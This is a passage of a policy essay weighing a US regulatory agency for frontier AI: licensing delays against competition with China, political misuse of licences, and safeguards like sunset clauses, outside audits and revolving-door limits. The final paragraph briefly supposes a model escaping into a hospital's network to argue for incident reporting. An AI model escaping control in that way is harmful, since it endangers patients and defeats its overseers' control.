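House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China. He added that AI companies can regulate themselves. In the same week, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sacks reportedly told Trump in May that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. He would rely on product liability instead, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

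Johnson's argument is about a moratorium, which an agency would not have to impose. Sacks's argument depends on where in the process the delay falls. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and that each generation of models takes six months to build. If every new model waits 30 days for a review before release, American customers are five months ahead instead of six. The developers can build the next model during the review, so the loss doesn't grow. But if they must also wait two months for a licence before each training run, they lose two months of their lead with every generation, and all six months after three generations.

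China also reviews AI before release. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The reviews mostly concern political content, but they still take time, and Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. An American agency could even protect the country's lead by making developers guard their weights, which a rival could otherwise steal instead of spending months catching up.

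Delays to the best American models could still lead businesses to turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no American agency can recall. Sacks raised a similar concern in June, when the Trump administration itself was limiting access to the strongest models. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he wrote that the United States deviates from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the administration's two directives on advanced AI that month as a more cautious stance. So even a government that takes the race with China very seriously has found some oversight worthwhile. Competition is a strong argument against long waits, especially before training, but a weak one against inspections and incident reports. If customers started switching to foreign models while American ones waited for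 review, the agency would know that it was taking too long.

### Political control over models

An agency that decides which models may exist gives the president who controls it a say in what hundreds of millions of people can ask and learn. A recent warning comes from American broadcasting, where the Federal Communications Commission licenses local television stations. In September 2025, its chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said that companies could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours, the station owner Nexstar, which needed the commission's approval for a merger, dropped Kimmel's programme and ABC suspended it. ABC brought it back within a week. The commission had issued no order that a court could review.

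Presidents already have views about what AI models should say. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are free of "ideological" bias. That order covers only the government's own purchases, but a licensing agency could apply such a test to every model in the country. It could also punish a company by delaying its licence decision.

Defenders of an agency answer that a president can already pressure developers, with fewer rules. The Brennan Center described the June 2026 ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 as "chaotic". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) notes that companies face significant pressure to cooperate even though the administration calls its framework voluntary. Representative Trahan argued that the FRONTIER Act would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside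 the national security agencies.

This reply works for corrective orders, which a developer can challenge in court, but only if Congress also closes the informal routes. It is much weaker for licensing, because the power to withhold permission quietly would be new. Congress could list the dangers that justify an order, such as an ability to break into computer systems, and forbid the agency to consider a model's political opinions. If two models then did equally badly on the same test and the agency acted only against the one whose developer had quarrelled with the president, people would naturally suspect misuse.

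### Which powers the objections count against

| Objection | Agency that registers, inspects and orders repairs | Agency that also licenses models |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Serious, because officials may overlook faults | Worse, because officials may also keep rivals out |
| Costs for small developers | Minor if the rules cover only big spenders | Serious if every developer needs a licence |
| Delay | Minor, because work continues unless officials object | Serious, because work stops until officials agree |
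| False assurance | Serious if developers choose and pay their checkers | Serious, because a licence looks like a guarantee |
| Outdated rules | Moderate, because inspectors can look beyond the rules | Serious, because an old test can block a safe model or pass a dangerous one |
| Competition with China | Minor if reviews are short | Serious if developers wait before training |
| Political misuse | Serious, but developers can challenge orders in court | Worse, because officials can punish by delaying |

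An emergency power to stop a model carries much the same political risk as a licence, and exercising it would also disrupt the people already using that model. But the power does not delay the many models that never trigger it.

### Safeguards for the agency

A sunset date, on which the agency's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, gives legislators a chance to end a failed regulator. Congress used one to close the Civil Aeronautics Board at the start of 1985. But a sunset can also end a regulator that people still want. The federal programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants' defences against terrorism lapsed in July 2023 after a single senator blocked its renewal, even though the House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it. Letting only the strongest powers expire, such as any licensing or emergency stop powers, would be safer. Registration and incident reporting would be permanent,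 so the government would still receive that information if Congress deadlocked.

Outside audits of the agency would probably offer more protection. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration without defending its own earlier decisions. A similar board for AI could investigate serious incidents, including the regulator's part in them. Because it would only advise, it might also keep some protection from the president. It would need a legal right to the agency's and developers' records.

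If the agency published its decisions, outsiders could compare how it treated different companies, which would make capture and political misuse easier to detect. The agency would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, and officials could use that exception to hide embarrassing findings. They would be less tempted to do so if the outside board and the relevant committees of Congress received the full file.

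Limits on moving between the agency and industry are harder to get right. Federal law already permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year. Banning officials from working for any frontier developer for several years after they leave would give them less reason to be lenient in the hope of a lucrative job. It would also deter many of the engineers the agency most needs, because few other employers want their skills. A longer ban therefore makes sense for the few people who sign orders. For testers, it should be enough to keep them off cases involving any company with which they are discussing a job.

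Exemptions protect small developers but can discourage them from growing past the cutoff. If the $10 million in compliance costs began at $50 million of revenue, a company earning $49 million would lose money by growing to $51 million. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would reduce this problem, and the agency could pay for a newcomer's first evaluation. The exemption should not cover inexpensive duties such as incident reporting, because a small company whose model escapes into a hospital's network can do as much damage as a large one.
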